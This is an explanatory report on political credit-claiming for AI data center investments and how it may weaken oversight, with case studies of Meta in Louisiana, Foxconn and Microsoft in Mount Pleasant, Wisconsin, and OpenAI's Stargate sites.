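# Political credit-claiming for AI investments and its effect on oversight

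## How investment announcements work and why they might weaken oversight

Politicians in many countries now present companies' spending on artificial intelligence as their own achievement, most often when a company plans a data center, a building that houses the computers that train and run AI systems. On July 13, 2026, Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, announced that Meta would raise its investment in a data center campus in rural Richland Parish from $10 billion to $50 billion. He and his economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, promised about 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. According to WRKF's public radio report, *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026), Landry was also asked about the term sheet, which outlines the deal, and said he didn't know what it looked like. "And I really don't care," he added, citing the results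 Meta was producing.

A governor who has publicly backed a project like this may find it awkward when a regulator finds fault with it, and that could weaken oversight. Oversight here means scrutiny of a company by regulators, legislators, auditors or courts, and it includes making rules. Some of those rules concern AI models, while others are part of environmental, planning, utility or competition law. In Richland Parish, the current issues are electricity regulation and public money.

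### Credit and blame

David Mayhew's 1974 book *Congress*, about how the wish for reelection shapes US legislators, lists credit-claiming as one of their three basic activities. Members claim credit by trying to make people believe that they personally caused the government to do something those people like. The claim has to be believable. Hardly anyone credits a single member with curbing inflation, but credit is more believable for a benefit that goes to one place and was apparently granted case by case with the member's help. Voters cannot easily check who did what, so a member may get credit "for the dam he had nothing to do with building."

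A data center resembles the dam in most respects, but Landry claimed to have influenced a private company, whereas Mayhew's politician claims to have influenced the government. A company's reasons for choosing a site are even harder for voters to see. Credit-claiming here therefore means any effort to make voters believe that a politician caused something desirable, including a company's investment.

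R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He listed several strategies for avoiding blame, including keeping a matter off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and defecting to the popular side. Both motives arguably appeared in Louisiana. Landry took credit for the investment. When reporters asked about the tax breaks, Bourgeois said that the sales tax exemption was already in state law and that parish officials had negotiated the property tax reduction without the state. That account may be accurate, but WRKF reported that neither the state nor the parish had published an estimate of what the exemptions would cost.

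Whether these announcements win votes is a separate question. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* found that constituents respond more to the number of credit-claiming messages than to the amounts of money involved, but *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) found that few such claims reach the public.

### What goes into the headline figure

The headline figure is the total sum of money or number of jobs in an announcement. The sum usually comes from an investment pledge, which is a company's public statement that it intends to spend the money, whether or not a contract requires it to.

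Most of the money in an AI data center goes into computers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Of that, $30 billion buys computing hardware and $14 billion covers land, buildings, construction labor, and electrical and mechanical equipment. A May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* is lower, at $38 billion per gigawatt. Meta's Louisiana site is planned to have 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a press release from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development. Actual costs vary by site, but at Epoch AI's prices that capacity would cost $190 billion to $220 billion, and $70 billion even without the computers. The announced $50 billion therefore presumably leaves out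 most of the chips or pays for only part of the campus, though the release has no breakdown that would show which. An announced figure can be lower than the cost of the finished site and still be much higher than the amount the surrounding area will receive.

Much of the hardware comes from abroad. In a July 2026 paper covered in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen cited the equipment's high import content as one reason it is hard to measure how much AI investment adds to US growth. Another Federal Reserve economist, Michael Waugh, found that Taiwan and Mexico together account for around half of US trade in AI products, according to Fortune (2026). The CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, offers a more favorable estimate that about 65 cents of each data center dollar is value added in the United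 States, which includes the profit margins American firms earn on chips made overseas. Including those margins is fair in a national estimate, but Nvidia's margins do little for Richland Parish because they go elsewhere.

The company in the headline may not be putting up most of the money, either. Under a joint venture that Meta (2025) announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the Louisiana campus and Meta kept 20%. Each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, so Meta's share is about $5.4 billion. Meta will rent the finished buildings on four-year leases with options to extend. Bisnow, a property news outlet, calls this short, since such leases usually run for at least ten years. However, Meta also guaranteed the venture a capped payment, under certain conditions,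 if it gives up a lease in the first sixteen years.

That agreement also shows how an announcement can present old plans as new ones. The $27 billion was public nine months before Landry's press conference, yet officials measured the increase from the 2024 figure of $10 billion. The state's web page, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Data Center in Louisiana*, goes further by putting "an Additional $50 Billion" above text that gives $50 billion as the total commitment.

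Investment totals can also include spending on power, and the same spending can appear in two totals. The utility Entergy Louisiana has made a $21.37 billion filing with state regulators in connection with the Meta project. WRKF reports that Meta's new investment also covers power infrastructure, so adding the two sums may count some of the same plants twice.

An option gives a company the right to do something later, such as build a second phase or renew a lease, without requiring it to. Officials do not expect the full Richland Parish campus before 2036, and demand for computing could change a lot by then.

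The legal form of a promise matters as much as its size. A letter of intent records that two parties mean to negotiate or proceed, but either can usually walk away from the main deal. A binding contract sets duties and gives each side a remedy if the other fails to perform them. In subsidy contracts the important remedy is the clawback, which lets a government recover its money if the promised jobs or spending do not appear. Press releases tend to call all of these "commitments", though lawyers are more careful. Meta's announcement of the joint venture ends with the standard warning that investors should not "rely on our forward-looking statements as predictions of future events."

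### Three kinds of jobs

Construction jobs are numerous and temporary. The Louisiana figure of 7,500 is the number of workers at the peak of construction, so it doesn't show how many will have work for the whole period. When the project was worth $10 billion, Louisiana Economic Development reported that Meta expected 500 or more permanent jobs at the finished site. At $50 billion, the number is about 1,000, so permanent jobs per billion dollars fell from at least 50 to about 20. Lannigan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* that in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned a $20 billion campus in Georgia with "up to" 1,000 permanent jobs. That is at most 50 per billion dollars, with no minimum promised.

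Economists estimate indirect jobs, meaning hiring by suppliers and other local firms, with a model that multiplies a project's spending or staff by a factor drawn from past patterns of trade between industries. Louisiana's agency estimated 1,000 or more indirect jobs in 2024 and 1,900 in 2026, both times about two for every permanent job. It then added the 1,900 to the 1,000 permanent jobs and advertised "over 2,900 new job opportunities," although nobody will be able to check the 1,900 by counting them. A Brookings Institution study, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, found that data centers create local jobs, though fewer than many proponents claim, and that the number depends heavily on the type of center.

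### From $10 billion to a local economy: an invented example

Suppose a governor and a company announce a $10 billion data center with 500 permanent jobs. Every number in the table is invented except the share for computing hardware, which follows Epoch AI's ratio of 30 to 44.

| Step | Billions of dollars left |
|---|---|
| Headline figure | 10.0 |
| Remove a second phase that the company may never build (4.0) | 6.0 |
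| Remove spending the company had announced a year earlier (1.0) | 5.0 |
| Remove servers and chips bought outside the state (68%) | 1.6 |
| Remove transformers, cooling units and other equipment made elsewhere (half of the rest) | 0.8 |
| Remove pay and profits that visiting crews and contractors take home (a quarter of the rest) | 0.6 |

The area receives $600 million, spread over the years of construction. If jobs grow in proportion to investment, the new $5 billion brings 250 permanent jobs. Meta's real Louisiana project is a rough comparison. By July 2026, Meta had contracted more than $1.6 billion with local companies, about 3% of the $50 billion, with years of construction left.

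None of this shows that the governor caused anything. Additionality is the part of an investment that would not have happened without the politician's action or the public subsidy. The case for a subsidy depends on the probability that it changed the company's decision, which announcements don't include. If the state waives a 5% sales tax on the $3.4 billion of servers, the waiver is worth $170 million. With a one-in-four chance that it decided where the company built, the expected gain is a quarter of the 250 permanent jobs, or about 63. The state loses revenue only if the company would have come anyway, so the expected cost is three quarters of $170 million, or $127.5 million. This is about $2 million per additional permanent job. With a three-in-four chance, the cost falls to about $230,000 per job.

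There is reason to suspect that additionality is often low. Brian Chen argues in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, that AI data centers have no shortage of private capital. The Regulatory Review counts 38 states with some tax incentive for them. A tax break may well move a project from Texas to Louisiana without adding to total investment in the country. Louisiana's governor could then claim additional investment, but a president would want to claim an increase in the national total.

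### Four routes from endorsement to weaker oversight

Investment announcements may weaken oversight by tying a politician's reputation to a project. A governor who has told voters that a project is a triumph has reason to delay an inconvenient inspection or commission a flattering review. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, lists overly positive policy evaluations among the behavior that scholars explain by such motives. Evidence would include messages in which aides discuss the publicity risk of an enforcement case, or critical reports that officials held back until after an election. If reputation is the cause, officials should also treat the firm more leniently after the endorsement, and more strictly again once a successor who never endorsed the project takes office.

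A company can also threaten to leave. The threat is strongest before construction starts and should fade once the buildings are up, though short leases can revive it every few years. Any town fears losing a large taxpayer, so the threat exists even without a political endorsement, but with one, the company's departure would also publicly humiliate the politician who gave it. Evidence that such a threat weakened oversight would include letters or testimony in which the company mentioned another site, proof that the other site could have taken the project, and a concession soon afterwards.

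Subsidies and contracts bind a government no matter who is in office. Chen describes the Trump administration acquiring equity stakes in key firms of the AI supply chain, and a government that owns shares loses money when its regulators hurt the company. A government can also come to depend on a company without owning shares. Richland Parish used tax revenue from the construction to pay teachers bonuses of up to $50,000, and leaders in Effingham County, Georgia, say that OpenAI's campus could let them abolish the county property tax on homes. If they did, county officials would think hard before refusing a permit. Evidence of such ties would include clauses that promise fast permits or freeze the rules, budgets that rely on the firm's payments, and clawbacks that officials could have used but waived. Secrecy agreements would also count, and dozens of Louisiana officials have signed them for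 large development projects, including the original Meta deal. If these ties are the main way that investments weaken oversight, a change of governor should do little to restore it.

Subordinates may go easier on a company without being told to. An inspector who has seen the governor praise a company on television can guess that a heavy fine would be unwelcome. This is the hardest route to document because nobody gives an order. Interviews with former staff might reveal it, as might drafts that became milder as senior officials reviewed them. A comparison between agencies would be more convincing. If this happens, officials whose boss is appointed by the governor should be more lenient toward the endorsed firm than officials who answer to a court or to their own voters.

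### Other explanations, and the opposite prediction

The Entergy filing shows that a single decision can prove little. Davante Lewis, an elected Louisiana utility regulator, argues that his commission is reviewing the filing too quickly and without the usual safeguards, under an accelerated process adopted as part of Landry's "Lightning Initiative." Consumer advocates say that ordinary customers could end up paying for the new gas plants if Meta leaves before its 20-year power contract ends. Landry and Entergy say that Meta is paying its way and will save other customers more than $2 billion. A fast review is compatible with all four routes, but also with a governor who simply thinks that regulators are slow.

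The first rival explanation to rule out is this kind of ideology, which can be tested by checking whether officials are just as lenient toward companies they never endorsed. If donations and lobbying explain the leniency, officials should also be lenient toward firms that spend money on them but that no politician has appeared beside. The Regulatory Review reports that industry associations have increased their lobbying to reinforce the view of data centers as job creators, so lobbying might produce both the endorsement and the leniency, with neither causing the other. Officials also openly cite national security. West Virginia's legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks when it barred local governments from limiting data centers. If security is the real motive, officials should favor every strategically important firm and show less favor to a data center campus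 with no strategic use.

The last rival explanation is that the official sincerely believes the project is lawful and useful. If the official is right, there is no leniency to explain. Enforcement is lenient when a firm faces fewer or weaker actions than another firm would for the same conduct. A case therefore needs an independent finding about the conduct, from a court, an auditor or a regulator elsewhere, before anyone asks about motives.

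Endorsement might instead increase scrutiny, because a record-breaking announcement attracts attention from journalists, political rivals and auditors. At Landry's own event, reporters pressed him about the incentives. The Gulf States Newsroom investigated the secrecy agreements, and Lewis objected to the pace of the power review. In June 2026, a month before the press conference, Landry had signed an executive order setting standards that large electricity users must meet before the state certifies their projects. This suggests he was not trying to shield Meta from all rules, although he was able to choose what the rules were.

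Fine counts can mislead when an endorsed company gets extra attention. Suppose inspectors and reporters uncover ten violations at an endorsed company, and the state punishes three. At a similar unendorsed company, they uncover four, and the state punishes two. The endorsed company has more penalties, but the state left a larger share of its violations unpunished (70% versus 50%).

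## Foxconn and Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin

Mount Pleasant is a village of about 28,000 people in Racine County, in southeastern Wisconsin. Two presidents have visited the county to celebrate technology companies' plans for the same former farmland. Donald Trump came in June 2018 to break ground on a factory for Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, but the company never built most of it. Joe Biden came in May 2024 to promote Microsoft's AI data center, the first part of which is now running.

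Foxconn planned to make flat screens in Mount Pleasant, so this wasn't an AI project, though the company later took part in an AI site in Ohio. The project's documents are still useful because they show what regulators told their superiors about a project that a president and a governor had promoted. Environmental groups obtained the regulators' emails, a federal appeals court reviewed the agency's decision, and the agency then redid its analysis with the same data. Few AI projects have left such records. Microsoft also took over part of the land that the village had cleared for Foxconn, and property taxes on its buildings are helping to pay for that work.

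### The Foxconn deal

In July 2017, Trump and Wisconsin's Republican governor, Scott Walker, announced at the White House that Foxconn would spend $10 billion on the factory and employ as many as 13,000 people. At the groundbreaking a year later, Trump called the plant the eighth wonder of the world. According to *Trump appointees ignored scientists on pollution requirements at Foxconn site in Wisconsin* (2019), a Bloomberg News story carried by the Star Tribune, Trump had helped broker a $4.5 billion package of government incentives. That is about $346,000 for each promised job.

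Most of the public money was to come from the state. Under a 2017 law, Wisconsin Act 58, Foxconn could earn up to $2.85 billion in refundable tax credits, which the state pays out in cash when they exceed a company's tax bill. The law added a sales tax exemption worth about $150 million. Mount Pleasant and Racine County committed about $764 million more, largely for land, roads, water mains and sewers. The legislature's fiscal office estimated that the state would not break even until about 2043, even if Foxconn built the whole project.

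Act 58 also relaxed environmental rules in a special zone for the factory. State agencies did not have to prepare an environmental impact statement, and Foxconn could fill certain wetlands and reroute streams without the usual state permits. It did have to replace each acre of wetland it filled with two. Because the law allowed this work, inspectors did not have to overlook violations. Legislators passed the exemptions before Foxconn had signed a contract, which makes them the clearest sign of the company's bargaining power.

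The village cleared the site by buying out dozens of homeowners, some of whom had only recently built their houses. It could threaten holdouts with eminent domain, a government's power to take private property for public use with compensation. In 2018 the village board declared the area blighted, which strengthened the village's legal position.

### What the contract saved

Foxconn changed its plans several times and hired far more slowly than it had promised. State officials counted 281 eligible employees at the end of 2019. The contract required at least 520 for that year's credits, so the state refused to pay. In April 2021 Walker's Democratic successor, Tony Evers, agreed to a new contract with the company that cut the plan to $672 million and 1,454 jobs, about 7% of the original investment and 11% of the jobs. Foxconn could now earn at most $80 million in state credits, or $55,000 per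 job, compared with $219,000 under the first contract.

The first contract had clawbacks, but Wisconsin's main protection was that it paid the credits only after Foxconn had hired people and spent money. When Evers renegotiated, the state had paid none of them, so it had nothing to recover.

Walker was enthusiastic about the factory, but his officials still wrote a fairly strict contract. His administration agreed to the hiring thresholds in 2017, and Foxconn missed the first of them in 2018, while he was still governor. The refusal to pay was therefore not simply a result of Evers being stricter with a project he had criticized before he took office.

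State and local governments had also paid to buy land, lay pipes and widen roads before any hiring, and they could not undo that spending when the jobs failed to appear. The village had some protection because its agreement required Foxconn to pay property tax on at least $1.4 billion of value from 2023, whatever the company built, but the people who had lost their homes had no such guarantee.

### How the EPA changed its mind about Racine's smog

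State legislators could waive state wetland permits but not the federal Clean Air Act, under which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone forms at ground level when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds from vehicles, power plants and industry react in sunlight. It can cause coughing, wheezing and sometimes permanent scarring of the lungs.

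In October 2015 the EPA lowered the ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion. To check a monitor against the limit, the agency takes the fourth-highest daily eight-hour average from each year and averages those figures over three years. A county fails if its own monitor exceeds the limit or if its emissions contribute to a violation nearby. The EPA then puts it in a "nonattainment" area, where the state has to require all reasonably available pollution controls and new factories face tougher permits. For Foxconn this could have meant buying expensive equipment or paying for emissions cuts elsewhere to offset its own.

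Walker began in September 2016 by asking the EPA to find that all of Wisconsin met the limit. Some of the state's monitors had recorded levels above it, which he blamed on emissions from other states. The EPA disagreed, and in December 2017 it proposed to list all of Racine, Milwaukee, Ozaukee, Washington and Waukesha counties.

Racine was on the list because it contributed to violations in Milwaukee and Ozaukee counties, not because of its own air. EPA's *Intended Area Designations for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2017) gives readings for Racine's monitor of 68 parts per billion in 2015 and 76 in 2016, but none for 2014, so there was no valid three-year average. Some accounts put the county's average at 74, which may come from later years but is not in the EPA's table. Clean Wisconsin's *Air Pollution Lawsuit*, a web page by the environmental group that sued over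 the decision, states that monitors showed Racine, Waukesha and Washington counties failing. That is wrong for the data the EPA used. Waukesha's monitor averaged 66, within the limit, and Washington had no monitor.

There was still a reasonable case against Racine County. The county emitted about 4,150 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2014, which was 8% of the total for the eight-county Milwaukee region and more than Ozaukee County, where readings at two monitors exceeded the limit. About a quarter of Racine County's working residents also commuted to the counties with violations.

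In February 2018 Walker and the state's Department of Natural Resources tried again, arguing that wind off Lake Michigan was bringing in ozone from elsewhere. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *EPA Expands Areas That Will Face Tougher Smog Regulations In Wisconsin*, the department attributed 79% to 81% of the ozone-forming emissions in the southwestern Lake Michigan region to the Chicago area. If the EPA insisted on listing anything, the department wanted it to list only narrow strips along the shore. The department estimated that air above the limit might reach up to 4.2 miles inland in Racine County, short of Foxconn's site beside Interstate 94.

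On April 30, 2018, the EPA dropped all of Racine County from the list, including the shoreline, which went further than the state's fallback would have. EPA's *Final Area Designations for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2018) has the same monitor readings as the proposal four months earlier, but the agency now gave more weight to Wisconsin's analysis of the lake winds and to pollution from sources that were not nearby.

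Agency staff had objected for weeks. On April 11 Jenny Liljegren, an EPA scientist with a background in ozone chemistry, wrote that she did "not see a sound technical basis" for the boundaries that staff were "being directed to finalize." In the same message, quoted further in WPR's *Emails*, she asked for "the wordsmithing of the legal and policy experts" and added, "I am still in disbelief." The direction apparently came from Scott Pruitt, whom Trump had appointed to run the agency.

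Scott Manley of Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce, the state's main business lobby, took the emails as a sign that lower-level staff liked to burden businesses with regulation. The EPA's lawyers said that drawing such boundaries often takes "tough judgment calls," which is fair, since the agency weighs several factors without a formula and its head has the final say. But those decisions still need reasons, and by May 2019 the EPA was asking a court to let it reconsider Racine and several other counties, while insisting that it was not admitting an error.

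### What the appeals court decided

In *Clean Wisconsin v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), three D.C. Circuit judges returned Racine's designation to the EPA for a new decision and left it in force in the meantime. Some summaries of the case incorrectly say that the court struck down the designation.

The opinion covers 17 counties in several states. For six of them, the judges examined the EPA's reasoning, found it inadequate and ruled for the challengers. They upheld the EPA's decision on one. The EPA offered no defense for the other ten, which include the "Milwaukee-area counties." Racine is in that group, so the judges never ruled on whether the evidence supported its designation.

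The court was unimpressed by the EPA's request for a second chance because the agency had said almost nothing about why it wanted one or what it would do with it. The court treated the request as a concession that the EPA's explanations fell short of the "reasoned decisionmaking" that the Clean Air Act requires, and told the agency to issue new designations as quickly as practicable.

The challengers had asked the court to cancel the designations it found unlawful, but the court left them in place, so Racine officially met the ozone limit from 2018 until the EPA finished its second review in 2021. Cancellation would not have triggered stricter controls either, because it would have left those counties with no designation.

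The new decision put the Foxconn site and the rest of Racine County, except its western part, in the nonattainment area. The EPA deliberately used the information it had in April 2018, which makes this close to a rerun of the original decision without Pruitt. In its *Revised Responses to Significant Comments* (2021), the agency rejected the argument that Wisconsin's ozone came only from elsewhere. Pollution from within the state can drift out over the lake on the morning breeze, turn into ozone there and blow back in the afternoon. The EPA was especially critical of the line the state had drawn to show where the bad air ended. State officials had based it on seven monitors, which the agency wrote had been "selectively chosen to achieve a desired and unsupportable outcome," and left out others that didn't fit.

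The change of president doesn't fully explain why the EPA changed its mind. The agency published the decision under Biden, but a table in its *Final Area Designations for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2021) dates the revised boundaries to January 15, 2021, five days before Trump left office, so his appointees had probably seen them by then.

### Did the EPA do it for Foxconn?

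There is good evidence that the EPA treated Racine County leniently in 2018. Its scientists said so at the time, its lawyers declined to defend the decision, and the agency later reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. It is much harder to show that Foxconn was the reason.

The Foxconn plant could have affected the EPA's decision only as an unstated reason, because the agency didn't include emissions from future factories in its analysis. It is natural to suspect that it did, since Trump and Walker had both staked their reputations on the factory, Walker lobbied the EPA, and Trump's appointee overruled the staff two months before the groundbreaking. But Walker had asked for the entire state to be found in compliance with air standards ten months before anyone announced the project, and the lines reporters quoted from the emails don't mention Foxconn.

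Waukesha and Washington counties, which had no Foxconn plant, also went from fully listed to fully exempt in April 2018, so Racine did not get special treatment. The pattern extends well beyond Wisconsin. Of the 16 counties whose designations the court sent back, the EPA tightened the designations for 13, announced plans to do so for two more, and kept its original decision for one, according to EPA's *Revised Air Quality Designations* (2021).

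The case of Monroe County, Illinois, looks a lot like Racine, except that in Illinois the EPA approached the state. The EPA had proposed to list the county as violating the ozone standard, and Illinois had agreed. Five days before the deadline, an EPA official emailed the head of the state's environmental agency to ask for a short call about ozone, saying Pruitt had asked him to reach out. The next day the agency head sent a one-page letter suggesting that the county could meet the standard after all, and the EPA decided that it did. The D.C. Circuit found the EPA's explanation inadequate.

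Wisconsin also kept its position after the politicians who had promoted Foxconn left office. In 2019 the state's new Democratic attorney general, Josh Kaul, told the court that the 2018 designations were correct, though that may not mean much, since attorneys general often defend positions they inherit. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Petition for Reconsideration and Stay of Revised Air Quality Designations* is stronger evidence. The department, by then part of the Evers administration, asked the EPA in 2021 to reconsider the wider boundaries. Foxconn had already shrunk its plans, so protecting the factory can hardly have been the main motive. States seem to dislike these designations whoever governs, because the designations make it harder to attract any large factory.

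The most likely explanation is therefore a general preference for lighter regulation, at the EPA and in Wisconsin, which Foxconn may have strengthened. A single case can't separate that preference from Foxconn's influence, though studies that compare many subsidized firms have a better chance. The emails give clearer evidence against the idea that officials usually go easy on a favored company without being told. The staff here spoke up and didn't soften their analysis, and their superiors had to give an instruction that left a written record.

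### Microsoft on the same land

Microsoft had already chosen Mount Pleasant when Biden visited in May 2024, having reached a development agreement with the village in 2023. Biden could claim credit for supporting the project, but hardly for bringing it there. He mocked Trump's groundbreaking for Foxconn and announced that Microsoft would invest $3.3 billion, with 2,000 permanent jobs to follow over time. The contrast with Foxconn was part of the appeal, and it gave Biden his own reason to want Microsoft's project to succeed.

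In September 2025 Microsoft announced a second facility for another $4 billion, bringing the total above $7 billion. Lehr (2026), in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, reported that the village board approved site plans in January 2026 for up to 15 more data centers over the next decade. In October Microsoft asked to put seven buildings on land where the board had approved nine, while increasing floor space from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet. Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, quotes a company spokesperson saying that the changes "in no way reflect a reduction in our ambition."

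The first facility opened in full in June 2026, ahead of schedule according to the company, which sets this project apart from Foxconn's factory. Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 550 full-time employees on site and expects around 800 in the village once the second facility, planned for completion in 2028, is fully running. It expects "hundreds more" with the northward expansion. The promise of 2,000 jobs had no deadline, so Microsoft has not broken it, but the company has delivered just over a quarter of that number and will be at 40% with two facilities. The number of jobs per dollar has also fallen. Biden's figures imply about 600 permanent jobs per billion dollars, while 800 jobs on more than $7 billion is at most about 115 per billion. That is still several times the roughly 20 that Louisiana expects from Meta.

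Some of the other numbers are easy to misread. Microsoft's count of nearly 10,000 construction workers includes everyone who contributed over two years, many of whom may have been there only briefly. Microsoft also estimates that it will have spent $4.7 billion "locally" on construction between 2024 and 2028, but it counts anywhere in Wisconsin as local. Its direct purchases came from 29 businesses in 11 counties.

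### Scrutiny the second time around

Outsiders had to push for information, first about water. In September 2025 the environmental group Milwaukee Riverkeeper sued the city of Racine, whose utility supplies the site, for records of how much water Microsoft would need. Within days the city released projections of up to 8.4 million gallons a year for the phases then planned. Foxconn's project had called for far more: in 2018 the state allowed Racine to divert up to 7 million gallons of Lake Michigan water a day, mostly for the factory. The amount Microsoft needed was therefore less alarming than the secrecy around it, although the projection predates the approval of 15 more data centers.

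The village has little say over electricity, which the state's Public Service Commission regulates. In 2025 the commission approved new gas plants that the local utility, We Energies, wanted largely to serve data centers. The utility also asked for a separate rate for very large customers, meant to keep the cost of such plants off household bills. Meta's project in Louisiana has caused the same argument over who pays.

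Noise has been the most immediate problem for the neighbors. They sued Microsoft in July 2026, a month after it announced the opening, and some have complained about dust, light and traffic. In October, the village's plan commission unanimously approved the revised layout with more than a dozen conditions. Nancy Washburn, a village trustee who sits on the commission, moved to add a condition asking Microsoft to look at noise protection for part of the site. Eight miles away in Kenosha, where Microsoft wants to build another data center, residents have called for a moratorium. They cited noise, water and a lack of transparency (Casey, 2026, *Kenosha Residents Seek Pause On Microsoft Data Center Plan*).

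Microsoft faces tougher air pollution rules than Foxconn would have faced in 2018 because of the revised ozone boundary. The Milwaukee area, which includes this part of Racine County, later missed its deadline for meeting the ozone limit. In January 2025, the EPA moved the area into the "Serious" category, which lowers the amount of pollution that triggers the strictest permit requirements. The change could matter for a campus with many diesel backup generators.

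The financial terms also changed, mostly in the public's favor. Under its 2023 agreement, Microsoft could receive up to $5 million a year from the village, but only after its buildings had created more taxable value than the agreement required. Microsoft has now qualified for the money and given it up. *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a September 2026 press release from the Village of Mount Pleasant, says the payment will go to the county's economic development corporation, which will keep about $100,000 and return $4.9 million to the village for tax relief and capital costs. "Taxpayers will benefit immediately," said David DeGroot, who has been village president since 2017 and also backed Foxconn.

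However, Microsoft's offer covers only local property tax incentives. Since 2023, Wisconsin has also exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. At its 5% rate, the state loses $50 million in revenue for every $1 billion of exempt servers, as much as ten years of the village incentive. Wisconsin may have learned from Foxconn's failure to avoid huge custom deals, but the exemption sets only a minimum investment, with no hiring targets like those that protected the state in the Foxconn deal.

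The village's finances give it the strongest reason to be lenient with Microsoft. In 2017 it created a special tax district to prepare the land for industry, where property taxes from new buildings repay what the local government spent to attract them. The Village of Mount Pleasant now says the district is in a healthy position to pay off those costs because of the taxes from Microsoft's and Foxconn's buildings. If officials refused Microsoft's next expansion, or delayed it over noise, they would give up revenue they have started to promise to residents. They would have this reason for leniency even if DeGroot had never praised the company.

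So far there is more evidence of this motive than of lenient treatment. A unanimous vote for a site plan does not prove leniency, particularly with a long list of conditions attached. The revised plan also came with a lower estimate of its taxable value, $7.7 million an acre instead of about $10 million. A village spokesperson told Casey that planners were being more conservative and that the taxes would still far exceed the cost of serving the site.

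## Stargate in the United States

Eight months after Joe Biden's visit to Mount Pleasant, Donald Trump attached himself to a far larger plan, and crews were working on its first site before he took office. On January 21, 2025, his first full day back as president, he stood in the Roosevelt Room of the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, which rents out computing power. He announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centers for OpenAI across the country. (OpenAI has since used the name abroad, as in Stargate UK.)

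Stargate's partners announced an investment of $500 billion over four years. They said $100 billion would come immediately, and Oracle promised 100,000 jobs, as Nolan (2025) reported in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* Trump did not offer funding, but he said he would use emergency declarations to get the projects built quickly. Nolan expected executive orders to secure their electricity.

Crews had started clearing land in Abilene, West Texas, by the end of May 2024, almost eight months before Trump spoke, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a web page that tracks the site through satellite images and company filings. The venture he presented wasn't doing the building. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* later relayed a report that the venture had signed no contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were going ahead without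 SoftBank.

Trump therefore can't have caused the one Stargate site that is now running. He may still have sped it up, or helped bring about six later sites where work began between mid-2025 and early 2026. OpenAI (2025) thanked him for speed and momentum when it announced five of those sites in September 2025. But a company that needs power permits has good reason to thank a president, and OpenAI didn't name any decision of his that made the difference. It also reported receiving more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, so it had many possible places to build.

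Other politicians also wanted credit. OpenAI and Oracle presented the new sites at the half-finished Abilene complex, where Senator Ted Cruz, Congressman Jodey Arrington, the mayor and a county judge joined the executives. The companies also stood to benefit from the politicians' presence. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, called the event "a victory lap of sorts" and described Altman pushing back against people who doubted the project's progress.

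### What is running and what is not

By April 2026 Stargate had seven US sites, with more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity. Epoch AI surveyed them that month and first estimated their operating capacity at 0.6 GW, all of it in Abilene. Oracle then posted that only 0.2 GW was running there, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW, which includes power for cooling and lighting as well as computers.

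Abilene has grown quickly since. On September 10, Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI. Those six provide about 0.9 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around November 1, which would complete the site's planned 1.2 GW. It extrapolated that date from the pace of earlier buildings because Oracle had not given one. Roughly a tenth to an eighth of Stargate's total planned capacity is therefore in use.

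| Site | Work began | Planned GW | Latest known state | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; the rest probably running by November | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Summer 2025 | 2.0 | Nothing running in July 2026; construction well advanced in October | November 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | Summer 2025 | 1.2 | Nothing running in July 2026 | End of 2028 |
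| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Fall 2025 | 2.2 | Under construction in September 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Fall 2025 | 1.4 | Major construction since April 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Fall 2025 | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared by April 2026 | Unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Early 2026 | 1.3 | Foundation work by April 2026 | Late 2028 |

Epoch AI's estimated completion dates put most of the sites within the four years Trump announced, which run until January 2029. It is too early to put Stargate in the same category as Foxconn's factory.

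Some of the more specific promises look less likely to be met on time. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that SoftBank had broken ground in Lordstown and would have a data center operating there in 2026. In April 2026, satellite images showed cleared land but no large-scale data center construction. OpenAI also said that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* estimates that the Milam site will be completed at the end of 2028, though it calls this estimate conservative.

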